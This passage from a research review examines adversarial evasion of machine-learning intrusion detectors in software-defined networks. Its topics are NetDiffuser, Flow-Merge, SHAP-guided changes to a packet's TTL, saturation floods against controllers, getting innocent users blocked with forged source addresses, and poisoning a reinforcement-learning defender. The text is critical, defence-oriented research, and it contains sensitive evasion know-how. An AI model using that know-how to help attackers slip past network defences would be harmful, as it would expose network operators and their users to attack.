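| | NetDiffuser | 89.12 | 65.71 | 46.84 | 47.45 |
| CICIDS2017, one hidden layer | Fast gradient | 95.30 | 5.59 | 70.96 | 25.54 |
| | NetDiffuser | 95.30 | 70.10 | 70.29 | 26.24 |
| CICDDoS2019, five hidden layers | Fast gradient | 99.82 | 66.04 | 94.25 | 5.58 |
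| | NetDiffuser | 99.82 | 97.39 | 64.37 | 35.51 |

Without the filter, NetDiffuser is much the weaker attack. On UNSW-NB15 it lowered accuracy by 23 points, against 73 for the plain method.

The 29.93 points come from the last two rows. NetDiffuser lowered that detector's accuracy by only 2.43 points, and the other 33 were lost when the filter was switched on. If the final accuracy covers only the remaining records, the filter must have removed mostly records that the detector would have labelled correctly. An operator who treats each removed record as an alarm would still have caught the attacks among them. The headline figure therefore mostly measures how poorly MANDA handles these records, and very little of it measures evasion of the detector. These accuracies also count false alarms.

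The paper argues that a moderate fall in accuracy is stealthier than a sudden collapse, which would alert the operators. This seems doubtful, because operators of a running network do not know the correct labels and so cannot see accuracy fall. They might notice a change in the number of alarms, but missed attacks do not raise alarms.

The evidence that the records look natural is better. It uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a filter rates a random adversarial record as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing). For Artifact, a filter first developed for images, this fell from 0.9985 to 0.5021 on UNSW-NB15 when NetDiffuser replaced the plain fast gradient method. For MANDA, it fell less, from 0.9181 to 0.7579. The abstract reports a reduction of "at least 0.267", but that was MANDA's largest fall. On CICIDS2017, the fall compared with the fast gradient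 method was only 0.03, and in one test on CICDDoS2019, MANDA did slightly better against NetDiffuser.

The altered records as a group were also closer to the clean data. On UNSW-NB15, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values would have to move to match another, fell from 0.1519 to 0.0187. But a set of records can have realistic averages and spreads while individual records contain values that are inconsistent with each other. The only check on individual records was a manual inspection of a sample for implausible values.

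### What each method guarantees

The three approaches protect different parts of validity:

| | Flow-Merge | GAN with fixed features | NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack still work? | Yes, if the attacker can send the extra traffic | Only if the fixed features cover everything it needs | No guarantee |
| Do the features agree with each other? | Mostly, but protocol shares and entropies can fail | Only if the designer adds rules for this | Usually plausible, but no rule enforces it |
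| What does the attacker need? | Benign traffic and the list of features | Many labels from the detector | The detector's gradients |

Flow-Merge has the strongest claim to validity because it is based on adding traffic, though its published formula is only approximate. NetDiffuser's records may be the hardest to recognise as altered, but its method gives the least assurance that they still correspond to an attack.

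In a doctoral thesis, Merzouk (2024) argues that adversarial examples are a concrete threat only if someone can implement them in a real network. The approaches differ greatly in how much work that would take. A Flow-Merge attacker already knows which packets to send (the flood and the cover traffic) but has to get the timing and the replies right. A GAN or a diffusion model gives the attacker only target statistics, and no packets could produce the statistics in some records.

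## Can explanations of a detector's decisions help an attacker?

If changing a single input is enough to fool a detector, an attacker does not need a trained generator, but they do have to find the right input. Explanation software ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its decisions, so its output could help the attacker find it.

Operators have their own reasons to run such software. According to *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), security practitioners hesitate to deploy deep-learning detectors because they cannot see how the models reach their decisions. In an SDN, the controller may block a user before an analyst looks at the alarm, and the analyst then needs a way to judge whether the block was justified. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas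 and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which practitioners valued explanations that helped them verify and investigate alerts.

### How SHAP divides up a decision

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which some GAN attacks use to choose functional features. SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, treating the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

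Suppose a detector uses only two features. One is a packet's time-to-live (TTL), a counter that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. The other is its TCP window size, the amount of data the sender is ready to receive. The detector outputs a probability that the traffic is malicious. SHAP compares the outputs with each feature known or unknown, and averages over values from other records where a feature is unknown. For one malicious flow, the results might be:

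| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 |
| TTL only | 0.70 |
| Window size only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Learning the TTL first raises the output by 0.30, and learning it after the window size raises it by 0.40. The TTL's SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.35. The window size adds 0.10 if learned first and 0.20 if learned second, so its value is 0.15. The two SHAP values add up to the whole rise from 0.40 to 0.90, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

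With *M* features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when only the features in *S* are known. With 60 features there are more than 10¹⁷ such sets, so software approximates the sum. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of altered records and uses only its outputs. Deep SHAP passes contributions back through the layers of a neural network, which requires access to the model's internals.

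### Changing one field of the fourth packet

In *When Explanations Help Attackers* (2026), Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues used Deep SHAP to attack a detector trained on InSDN. The detector's input was six values from each of a flow's first 10 packets: length, time since the previous packet, direction, TCP window size, TTL and TCP flags. Shorter flows were padded with zeros. The detector was a convolutional network with about 540,000 parameters and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 99.96%.

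They computed SHAP values for 100 malicious flows that the detector had labelled correctly, converted each value to a share of the flow's total, and took the median across flows. The TTL of the fourth packet ranked highest. Across all 10 packets, TTL accounted for more than 40% of the total for every type of attack, window size for 23% to 28%, and direction for 11% to 27%. Packet length and timing contributed almost nothing, which is a warning sign because floods and password guessing differ from ordinary use largely in the size and timing of their packets.

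The attack then worked as follows:

1. Raise or lower the top-ranked value in whole-number steps towards its limits, checking the detector's label.
2. Stop at the smallest change that makes the label benign.
3. If no change works, restore the value and try the second-ranked one, then the third.

Changing only the TTL of the fourth packet evaded detection for 94 of 100 other malicious flows. Changing the second- and third-ranked values did not help with the remaining six. When Mangiacapre and colleagues instead changed randomly chosen values, one at a time, they evaded detection in 54% of cases.

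These two figures are not directly comparable. The random test used "the same 100 biflows" as the guided attacks, but the guided attacks covered two sets of flows. That phrase probably refers to the first set, which supplied the explanations, whereas the 94% comes from the second. The random attack could also try up to three values per flow. If it used all three tries on each of the 46 flows where it failed, it made between 192 and 300 tries, and 18% to 28% of them worked. By that measure, the ranking helped more than the two figures suggest. But it is unclear whether a random try searched a field's whole range or tested just one new value. If it tested only one, part of the gap comes from the search, not the explanations.

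The random test also shows that a feature with a high SHAP value is not always a useful target. Changing the direction of a packet never worked, despite its large share of the total. Changing the flags, which had only a marginal share, worked every time on four of the 10 packets, though each of these results probably rests on a handful of tries. SHAP measures how much a feature's present value contributes to the decision, but an attacker needs to know how much the output would change if the feature took another value. Direction has only two possible values, while the detector treated the flags as a number that could vary widely.

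### What the detector had learned

Mangiacapre and colleagues found that the fourth packet of benign flows mostly had a TTL of 128, a value that never occurred there in malicious flows. The difference probably comes from the machines that produced the traffic. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, explain that the sender's operating system sets the initial TTL, commonly 64 on Linux and Mac computers, 128 on Windows and 255 on some network hardware. Each router then subtracts one. The TTL on arrival therefore depends on the sender's system and distance, not on the traffic's purpose. If the benign and malicious traffic on InSDN's virtual testbed came from different systems, the detector could score almost perfectly by telling the systems apart.

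Other datasets have the same problem. In 2021, *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection* showed that a single TTL feature of UNSW-NB15 detected attacks nearly as well as the full set of 38 features, and found no plausible reason why this would happen in a real network. In CICIDS2017, the attacks came from hosts outside the recorded network and the benign traffic from hosts inside it.

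Copying the benign value was not enough to evade the InSDN detector. The TTL had to go well beyond 128, which Mangiacapre and colleagues attribute to the other fields, since these still counted towards "malicious". A simple linear detector can illustrate this. Lundberg and Lee show that if its features are independent, each feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average. Suppose the average TTL is 96, its weight is −0.02 and the other fields contribute +1.5, with a total above zero meaning "malicious":

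| TTL | Contribution of TTL | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | +0.64 | 2.14 |
| 128 | −0.64 | 0.86 |
| 171 | −1.50 | 0.00 |

In this example, the attacker has to exceed 171, although hardly any benign traffic has a value that high. A convolutional network is not linear, but it can extrapolate in a similar way where it has few training examples. The successful changes therefore probably exploited the detector's behaviour on values it had rarely or never seen, rather than making the flows look like benign traffic. A simple check might catch some of these changes. For example, no common system starts at 180, and a packet that started at 255 would have had to pass through 75 routers to arrive with that value.

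### Does the sender control the value that arrives?

The sender chooses the initial TTL, so an attacker who knows the number of routers on the path can work out which value to send. Since the maximum is 255, an outsider 12 routers away could deliver any value up to 243, and a compromised host close to the detector could deliver almost any value. Unlike most of the changes in earlier experiments, raising the TTL has no drawback for the attacker, because it does not slow a flood or change its contents. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) chose TTL for its attack experiments because it is easy to manipulate in real packets.

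However, the attacker controls only the packets they send. Mangiacapre and colleagues report a 100% success rate for changing the TTL of the second packet, but in a TCP connection that packet is the server's reply, so a client attacking a server could not change it. The fourth packet usually comes from the client when it requests a web page, but often comes from the server in FTP, where the server sends the first message. Some flows in a SYN flood have no fourth packet, and the paper does not mention excluding them. Giving a TTL to a missing packet would produce an impossible record.

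A network can also rewrite the field in transit, and OpenFlow has optional actions for this. Mangiacapre and colleagues edited the detector's inputs rather than sending altered packets, so the 94% is a feature-space result. It should carry over to real traffic more easily than most such results, but only for flows in which the attacker sends the fourth packet.

### Two other attacks guided by explanations

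Okada and colleagues did send altered packets. Their *XAI-driven Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detectors* extends a white-box attack from 2024, according to *Article published in the International Journal of Information Security*, a 2025 announcement by ANR GRIFIN, the research project behind the collaboration. It replaces the earlier explanation method, which needs the detector's gradients, with Kernel SHAP, which does not.

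In one study, researchers examined why the detector missed some attacks, rather than why it caught others. They ranked the features that contributed to the misses and compared missed attacks with detected ones. They then chose by hand a feature they could change without affecting many others. This required judgement because some of the highest-ranked features, such as the application protocol, cannot be changed without changing the attack.

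Okada and colleagues tested two attacks: password guessing against an FTP server, and cross-site scripting, which plants a script in a web page. One detector was first trained on CICIDS2017 and the other on TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. Password guessing evaded the CICIDS2017 detector in 95.65% of cases, and evasion succeeded in every case for the other three combinations of attack and detector. Okada and colleagues confirmed that the altered attacks still worked, which is stronger evidence of validity than any check on feature values. But they had fine-tuned both detectors on traffic from the same small laboratory, where a few programs produced all the benign and malicious examples. These detectors too may have learned traffic patterns specific to particular programs, which would make them easy to fool.

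In *A DeepSHAP-based Adversarial Attack on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Chung and Han (2026) used Deep SHAP to identify the most influential features and let projected gradient descent change only those. An autoencoder reconstructed the resulting records with less error than records from ordinary attacks, so they would be harder to detect by reconstruction error. Mangiacapre and colleagues object that gradient methods of this kind often produce unrealistic changes, and that Chung and Han compute a new explanation for each record instead of testing whether one record's explanation also works for others.

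| | Mangiacapre and colleagues | Okada and colleagues | Chung and Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access assumed | The model itself | Inputs and output scores | The model itself |
| Data | InSDN | CICIDS2017, TON_IoT and laboratory traffic | X-IIoTID (industrial devices) |
| Change | One field of one packet | One flow feature, by altering packets | A few features of the record |
| Evasion | 94% | 95.65% to 100% | "Competitive" with ordinary attacks; no rate in the abstract |

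### Should operators keep explanations secret?

None of these experiments tests an attacker who sees only leaked explanations. Mangiacapre and colleagues checked the detector's label after every step, and Okada and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers often cannot obtain output scores. An attacker with the access that Deep SHAP requires can already tell from the model's gradients which features to change, so explanations add little.

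A leaked ranking would most help an attacker who can only send traffic and see whether it arrives. Even for that attacker, the InSDN results suggest that it would save few tries. About one random change in four worked, and the same change to the fourth packet's TTL worked on nearly all new flows, so an attacker without the ranking might need only a few failures to find a change they could reuse. With automatic blocking, however, each of those failures could get the attacker blocked.

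Secrecy also cannot hide patterns in public data. Anyone can download InSDN and count TTL values, or train a substitute model and explain its decisions instead. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) uses Shapley-based rankings in an attack meant to transfer between models, and calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

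Explanations help the defender more concretely. The detector's F1 score of 99.96% did not reveal a problem, but the SHAP ranking identified the field responsible. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, recommends removing such fields or replacing them with more general ones, but this may not be enough. Atif and Ali trained a classifier without TTL on one network and tested it on another, where it missed 97% of attacks. It missed 99% when they also removed packet lengths, and 13% when they removed TCP window sizes and the server's TCP flags as well. Its F1 score on the original network stayed above 99.6% throughout. Window size was the second most influential field in the InSDN detector, so removing only TTL there might lead the detector to rely on another trait of the same machines.

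Explanations can also mislead the defender. SHAP and similar methods query the model with altered records, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues point out that many of these records break protocol rules. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats traffic that cannot exist. Different methods can also disagree. On NSL-KDD, SHAP and another method, LIME, ranked the features of the same neural network, and the correlation between the rankings was slightly negative (−0.137). *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* found that SHAP conflicted with a third tool, Trustee, for most of the detectors it examined.

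This unreliability probably hurts analysts more than attackers, because an attacker who follows a wrong explanation finds out when the traffic is blocked, while an analyst may never find out. Before deployment, analysts can run the same test an attacker would, changing each top-ranked field to see whether the label flips. If the label flips when they change a field that an attacker could also change without weakening the attack, the detector needs repair, whether or not anyone outside has seen the ranking. A leaked ranking is much less dangerous once the top-ranked features are ones the attack needs, such as the number of SYN packets in a SYN flood. Until then, it makes sense to restrict access to explanations as tightly as access to the model.

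## What happens to the controller when the detector is fooled?

A flood that evades the detector harms its target on any network. In an SDN, it can also overload the switches and the controller. The detector can also flag innocent traffic, and a controller that automatically blocks flagged traffic will then cut off legitimate users.

### How a flood saturates the network

Since packets that match no flow entry usually go to the controller, an attacker can create work for it by sending packets with constantly changing false source addresses. *Detecting Saturation Attacks in SDN via Machine Learning* (Khamaiseh, Serra and colleagues, 2019) describes how the resulting packet-in messages use up the controller's processor and memory and congest its channel to the switch. The controller's replies then fill the switch's flow table with useless entries, leaving no room for the rules that legitimate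 traffic needs. The survey *Modern DDoS Threats and Countermeasures* (2025) treats these as separate attacks, control-plane saturation and data-plane saturation, but one flood can cause both.

If λ new flows arrive each second and each entry stays in the table for *T* seconds, the table needs room for

*N* = λ*T*

entries. With 2,000 entries and a lifetime of 10 seconds, 200 new flows a second fill the table. At 64 bytes per packet, and one packet per flow, that is only about 0.1 megabits per second. The researchers behind *Safeguard* sent 30 to 50 megabits per second towards the controller and expected their system to treat tens of megabits in the control plane as malicious. A flood could fill this table with about 1/300 of their lowest rate.

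Now suppose that legitimate users start 50 flows a second, an attacker starts 1,000, and the detector misses a share *m* of the attacker's flows. If the network drops the detected flows before they need a rule, λ = 50 + 1,000*m*:

| Share missed | New flows per second | Entries needed | New flows that find room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 500 | 100% |
| 10% | 150 | 1,500 | 100% |
| 15% | 200 | 2,000 | 100% |
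| 50% | 550 | 5,500 | 36% |
| 100% | 1,050 | 10,500 | 19% |

The detector can miss up to 15% of the flood without harming the flow table, but beyond that, legitimate flows start to lose space in it. This threshold falls as the flood grows, to only 1.5% at 10,000 new flows a second. An attacker who cannot fool the detector more often can therefore get the same effect by sending more flows.

A detector that labels whole time windows catches or misses all the flows in a window together, rather than missing a steady share of them. In this example, the full flood would fill the table's 1,500 free entries in 1.5 seconds. With one-minute windows, even a perfect detector would respond long after the table was full.

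The controller's load depends on more than the number of flows. *A Method of DDoS Attack Detection and Mitigation* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2023) measures it as the total rate of packet-in messages from all of a controller's switches, divided by the rate the controller can process. A flow that crosses several switches may trigger a message at each. The paper also notes that a switch whose memory is full has to send the controller the entire unmatched packet instead of just its header. In that case, padding the packets, one of the alterations Aiken and Scott-Hayward used to evade detection, would also add to the load on the channel between switch and controller.

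This assumes that the controller creates a separate rule for each new flow. If it installs broad rules in advance, packets with false addresses can match an existing rule and never reach the controller.

### Evading a detector of saturation attacks

Khamaiseh and colleagues built detectors that count messages between the switch and the controller. Each record's four features are the numbers of packet-in messages, packet-out messages, rule changes and TCP acknowledgements in one time window. They collected the data on a physical network with one switch, a Floodlight controller and five hosts, and on Mininet networks with 10 to 200 switches. They ran 31 attacks on each network, covering every combination of five flooding techniques. A k-nearest neighbours detector using one-minute windows detected 95% of attack records on the physical network and 99% in simulation.

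Khamaiseh, Alsmadi and Al-Alai then tried to evade such detectors in *Deceiving Machine Learning-Based Saturation Attack Detection Systems in SDN* (2020), reducing the recall of k-nearest neighbours from 96% to 8%. According to Alatwi and Morisset, the training data came from the 2019 work, so the detectors probably used the same four counts. A traffic generator altered the packet rate of SYN, UDP, ICMP and mixed-flag TCP floods and how often their IP and Ethernet source addresses changed. The other targets included naive Bayes, a support vector machine, a neural network and an isolation forest, which looks for unusual records without labels.

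The isolation forest did worst. Its recall fell from 72% to 5% and its precision from 76% to 2%. Evasion alone cannot explain the fall in precision. For every 100 attack records, the detector originally caught 72 and raised about 23 false alarms. With the same number of false alarms, five detections would give a precision of about 18%. A precision of 2% implies about 245 false alarms, so either the second test contained far more benign traffic or the detector mislabelled much more of it.

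It is also unclear how much damage the altered floods could still do. The detector's features partly measure the harm, so an attacker who lowers the count of packet-in messages also reduces the controller's load. Suppose a flood sends 1,000 packets a second, each from a new address. If the address changes only every tenth packet, the flood creates 100 new flows a second. With another 50 a second from legitimate traffic, the table in the example above needs 1,500 entries and no longer overflows. The attacker could instead create new flows by varying port numbers, but only if the rules match on ports.

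Alatwi and Morisset report how detection changed but give no measurements of the controller or the flow table under the altered floods. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that the floods can evade detection, but not that they still cause saturation when they do. An attacker needs both, which is possible if the table fills at a rate too low for the detector to flag. Low-rate attacks are designed to exploit this gap. *Q-MIND* (2019) presents a detector for such attacks that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best.

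The 2019 results suggest that a successful attack may also become harder to detect even if the attacker changes nothing. Khamaiseh and colleagues found that most missed records came from the end of an attack. By then, the switch, the controller and the channel between them were so overloaded that fewer messages got through, and the message counts looked like those of normal traffic. An attacker who evaded detection for the first few minutes might not need to keep disguising the attack.

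This could also explain why long windows worked badly. With 18-minute windows in simulation, k-nearest neighbours caught only 19% of attack records. But each simulated attack lasted about 20 minutes, so these models also had few separate examples to learn from.

Attackers can also use a kind of flood that the detector wasn't trained on. When Khamaiseh and colleagues left attacks with false IP addresses out of the training data, the support vector machine detected 70% of them in simulation but only 17% on the physical network.

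### What losing the controller does to a network

*Security Evaluation in Software-Defined Networks* (2024) reports a test of an undisguised attack, a SYN flood aimed at the port on which an ONOS controller listens for its switches. Data traffic did not recover until the researchers reconfigured the service that carried it. This is strong evidence that losing the controller can do lasting harm, but the attacker needed a route to that port, which a careful operator would not give ordinary users.

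Dividing control among several controllers does not remove the problem. In *Proactive DDoS Detection and Mitigation in Decentralized Software-Defined Networking via Port-Level Monitoring*, Swileh and Zhang (2025) argue that flooding one controller could leave the others with outdated routes and cause failures to spread. *Modern DDoS Threats and Countermeasures* describes another attack, CrossPath, that needs no flood of new flows. The attacker sends bursts of data, watches for delays in control messages to find links that carry both data and control traffic, and then congests those links. A detector that only counts packet-in messages could easily miss this attack.

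Limiting the rate of requests to the controller protects it regardless of the detector's output, and the review *Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* (2025) lists this among the reported defences. But a limit that treats all new flows alike also rejects legitimate ones.

### When the controller blocks the wrong user

An attacker may be able to get another user blocked without an adversarial example. The controller that Benlloch and colleagues programmed drops all traffic from a source address once it detects an attack. An attacker could send an obvious flood with another user's address forged as the source. The detector would correctly label the flood as an attack, and the controller would block that user instead of the attacker.

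Swileh and Zhang's system instead blocks the switch port where the attack enters. That avoids this mistake, but a port connected to a wireless access point may serve many people, who would all lose service. The system restores the port after the attack stops, so an attacker behind the same access point could send another burst each time service returned.

The attacker could also alter benign traffic until the detector flags it. Alatwi and Morisset describe two such experiments on Kitsune, an autoencoder-based detector for connected devices. Clements and colleagues (2019) made it flag benign traffic in 100% of cases with the Carlini-Wagner and ElasticNet attacks, but in only 4% with the fast gradient method. Qiu and colleagues (2020) altered benign video-streaming traffic to cause false alarms and report success rates above 95%. Neither experiment involved an SDN. Their success rates, like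 Flow-Merge's near-perfect rate of getting benign TCP records labeled malicious, measure how often the detector mislabeled traffic, not how much service was lost.

An attacker usually has to be on the path of another user's traffic to alter it. An attacker who isn't on the path could try to get their own packets counted in the same record as the victim's, which is easier when the detector summarises a whole port or time window than when it examines each flow separately.

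Legitimate users can trigger a block even when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues point out that a sudden burst of normal use looks very similar to a DDoS attack. Their defence moves some switches to a less busy controller, then checks how evenly traffic is spread over addresses, and runs a neural network only if that check finds an anomaly. If the neural network confirms an attack, the controller blacklists the source and shares the blacklist with neighbouring controllers. Sharing stops an attacker from evading the block by moving to another part of the network, but it also spreads the effect of any false alarm.

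Swileh and Zhang use a general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-v3, to classify traffic statistics from each port, without training it for the task. They report 100% recall and 99.97% precision. Their abstract reports no test on floods altered to fool the model, so these figures give little indication of how easily an attacker could trigger or avoid a block.

### Misleading a defender that learns

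A program that chooses among several responses gives the attacker another target. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, trained such a program on a Mininet network with 32 nodes, 48 links and an OpenDaylight controller. The attacker started with three compromised nodes and tried to reach a critical server.

At each step, the defender received 80 values, one for each node showing whether it was compromised and one for each link showing whether it was on. It then chose one of 68 actions: isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing. It earned rewards for keeping the server safe and for keeping other nodes uncompromised and reachable from the server. Without interference, one learning algorithm preserved 21 nodes and another 20, so even a successful defence left about a third of the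 network compromised or cut off.

The attacks poisoned the defender's training, which Han and colleagues assume continues while the system runs. The first attack reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, so good actions looked bad. This slowed learning, but the defender still found the best actions.

Falsifying the reported state of the network worked much better. At each step, the attacker made one healthy node appear compromised and one compromised node appear healthy. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total future reward that the defender expects from action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The attacker chose the false reports δ to

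minimise *Q*(*s*′ + δ, *a*′)

where *s*′ is the true new state and *a*′ is the action that the defender would otherwise have preferred. The false reports made the best action look unattractive, so the defender learned to isolate the wrong nodes or to act too late. The average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 with the first algorithm and from 20 to 4.9 with the second, although the attacker had changed only two of the 80 values at each step.

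Those results required full access to the model and the ability to falsify any node's state. When Han and colleagues let the attacker falsely report only two nodes as compromised and two as healthy, the defender still preserved fewer than half of the nodes on average. Attacks planned on a substitute model were only slightly less effective. Falsifying only the first three steps of each training episode did less damage but still worked. In a preliminary test, slightly increasing the rewards for good actions made one of the defenders much less vulnerable.

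In practice, an attacker might falsify a node's state by fooling the intrusion detector. A missed attack makes a compromised node appear healthy, and a false alarm makes a healthy node appear compromised. Han and colleagues instead changed the reports directly, and getting a detector to make exactly the right two errors at every step would be much harder. They also assumed an attacker who follows fixed rules, and a detector that catches 90% of compromises and raises no false alarms before the attack. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen errors can ruin a learned response, but not that an attacker could cause those errors by sending packets.

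### What would a conventional network suffer?

A conventional router forwards packets by destination, using routes it has already computed, so a flood of new source addresses does not require new routes or a decision from a central controller. The flood can still exhaust the network's bandwidth, and it can fill the connection tables of any firewalls that record every connection.

A conventional intrusion prevention system that automatically drops suspicious traffic can also cut off innocent users. In an SDN, automatic blocking is easier to set up, and one mistaken decision can take effect across many switches.

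| Harm | Evidence in SDNs | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| An undisguised flood overloads the controller | Shown on test networks | No central controller to overload, but servers, links and firewalls can still fail |
| A disguised flood evades detection and then saturates the SDN | Evasion shown; saturation afterwards only argued | Evasion is equally possible, but the harm falls mainly on the target |
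| A false alarm makes the network block an innocent user | Argued; mislabelling shown, but not the loss of service | The same, if blocking is automatic |
| False reports mislead a learning defender | Shown in emulation, with reports changed directly | The same, if it has such a defender |

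## Do laboratory results predict what would happen on a running network?

Nearly every experiment described so far used an emulated network, a public dataset or both. Such experiments can show that a weakness exists, but they are much less reliable for predicting how often an attack would succeed elsewhere, because their traffic is simpler than real traffic and many of the attacks never produced a packet. Researchers also disagree about whether evasion is practical.

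### The usual testbed

A typical SDN testbed fits on one computer. Mininet creates the hosts, each with its own network address. Open vSwitch, a software switch, forwards their packets, and a controller such as Ryu or POX sends it rules over OpenFlow. Researchers run ordinary programs on some hosts and attack tools on others, and record the packets. They know when each attack ran and from which address, so they can label the flows automatically.

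Running the hosts, a software switch and the controller on the same processors is cheap, and other groups can repeat the set-up. The control logic is realistic, since the controller would send the same messages to a physical switch. Timing and capacity are less realistic. A flood can slow the controller just by using up the shared processor time, and a software switch keeps its flow table in ordinary memory, which has far more room than the specialised memory of many hardware switches. A finding that a classifier misses slow floods should therefore apply to a running network better than a measurement of how quickly a flood saturates the test network.

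Di Gennaro compared 11 intrusion datasets recorded on SDNs. Ten came from entirely virtual networks, and one, on slow attacks against applications, came from a network with physical switches. Most of the networks had a single controller, usually POX or Ryu. The networks whose size is known had 5 to 120 hosts.

A dataset can have many records but little variety in its traffic. The two parts of one dataset for connected devices have 27.9 million and 30.2 million records, but they came from networks of 12 and 17 hosts. Attack rates can be unrealistic too. In HLD-DDoSDN, a dataset designed to cover both fast and slow floods, the "high-rate" floods run at about 33 packets per second, while the single host in Amaral and colleagues' small test sent 639 packets per second.

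### How InSDN was recorded

The InSDN dataset was recorded on four virtual machines. One ran Kali Linux, a system that includes attack tools, and another was a deliberately vulnerable server called Metasploitable 2. The third ran the ONOS controller, and the fourth ran Mininet with Open vSwitch. CICFlowMeter computed more than 80 features per flow from the recorded packets.

InSDN has 343,939 flows, of which 68,424 are normal and 275,515 (80%) are attacks. On most networks, attacks are rare. The attacks in InSDN include floods, probes, password guessing, attacks on web applications, botnet traffic and break-ins through vulnerable services. Some of these classes are very small, and a later dataset, NITSDN, was created partly because InSDN has too few botnet flows.

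All of InSDN's features come from packets. The dataset contains no OpenFlow counters, controller events or controller load measurements, so researchers cannot use it to test a detector like Khamaiseh and colleagues', which counts messages between the switch and the controller.

Di Gennaro also tested how much information a classifier needs to do well on InSDN. He trained six kinds of classifier to separate one type of attack at a time from normal traffic, after removing addresses, ports and timestamps. He ranked the features by their SHAP values and added them one by one until accuracy reached 90%. For DDoS attacks, five of the six classifiers needed only one feature. A decision tree that used only the total length of the packet headers sent back by the destination was 99.6% accurate. When one feature separates the classes this well, a high score is weak evidence of how a detector would perform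 on more varied traffic.

For rarer attacks, a target of 90% accuracy was too easy to meet. Using only the number of SYN flags, k-nearest neighbours reached 98.448% accuracy on denial-of-service attacks from one source, but it seems to have detected none of them. Its precision was 49.224% and its recall exactly 50%, apparently averaged over the two classes. A model that labels every flow normal would get exactly these figures if 98.448% of the flows were normal. Its recall would be 100% for normal traffic and 0% for attacks, which averages 50%, and its average precision would be half of 98.448%.

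Di Gennaro found another sign of artificial traffic in the password-guessing flows. In normal traffic, the size of the largest packet varied widely from flow to flow, but in these flows it hardly varied, probably because the attack scripts repeated almost the same exchange each time. Real campaigns that use different tools and servers would vary more.

His own dataset, KRONOS-SDN, is meant to fix several of these problems. It has more variety than InSDN, covering seven days on a network with separate areas for servers, office computers and connected devices. It also includes the processor and memory load of selected machines. However, the normal traffic still came from scripts rather than real users, following a weekly schedule with some random variation, and the whole network ran on one physical server.

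### What CICIDS2017 and CICIoT2023 can stand for

Neither of these datasets comes from an SDN. This hardly matters for some questions, because a download contains about the same number of packets and bytes however the switches got their rules. If a detector on a separate server computes its features from copies of packets, an attack that fools it on CICIDS2017 is reasonable evidence that the same design would be vulnerable in an SDN. Timing would probably differ, because the first packet of a new flow may have to wait for the controller.

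These datasets are much less informative about a detector that reads OpenFlow counters, because most of the features it would learn from them would be unavailable once it was deployed. They also contain no flow tables or packet-in messages, and no blocking rules whose effects an attacker could observe. Di Gennaro warns that training on conventional datasets can produce overly optimistic results and detectors that generalise poorly to real SDNs.

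CICIoT2023 adds traffic from connected devices. A detector that does well on both datasets can handle more than one kind of traffic, but it has still not been tested in an SDN.

### How good scores mislead

Researchers commonly shuffle all the flows in a dataset, train on most of them and test on the rest. Di Gennaro's experiments on InSDN used five-fold cross-validation, a version of this that holds back a different fifth of the flows each time. But a flooding tool produces thousands of nearly identical flows. Even if a test flow from the tool has only five near-copies, the chance that all five are in the same held-back fifth is about 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Almost every such flow will therefore have a near-copy in the training data, and a model can score well by memorizing it.

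A fairer test keeps a whole attack session, a later day or a different network out of the training data. Results can be much worse on such tests. Atif and Ali's classifier, for example, missed 97% of attacks on a second network.

A random split also hides testbed artefacts, such as the difference in time-to-live values in InSDN, because the training and test flows come from the same machines. If a detector relies on an artefact, the measured evasion rate can be too high, because an attacker who changes that value will succeed easily, or too low, because an attacker who changes anything else may fail. Neither result would apply to an operator's detector trained on other traffic.

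Even an accurate false positive rate is easy to misread. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.34% of benign flows and the network carries a million benign flows a day:

1,000,000 × 0.0034 = 3,400 false alarms a day

That is one every 25 seconds. Now suppose there are also 1,000 malicious flows a day and the detector catches 99% of them. The share of alarms that are correct is:

990 / (990 + 3,400) ≈ 23%

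On a test set that is 80% attacks, like InSDN, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%. An operator might group alarms from the same user, which would leave fewer cases to examine.

An operator who gets too many false alarms will probably raise the alarm threshold, and a smaller change is then enough to get an attack past the detector. Zaro set thresholds for a false positive rate of 1%, which on this network would mean 10,000 false alarms a day. The detectors in that experiment might have been easier to evade with a higher threshold.

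### The argument that evasion is impractical

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) is the most direct challenge to research on evasion. It reviews work published since 2022 and presents an attack tree, a diagram of everything an attacker would have to achieve.

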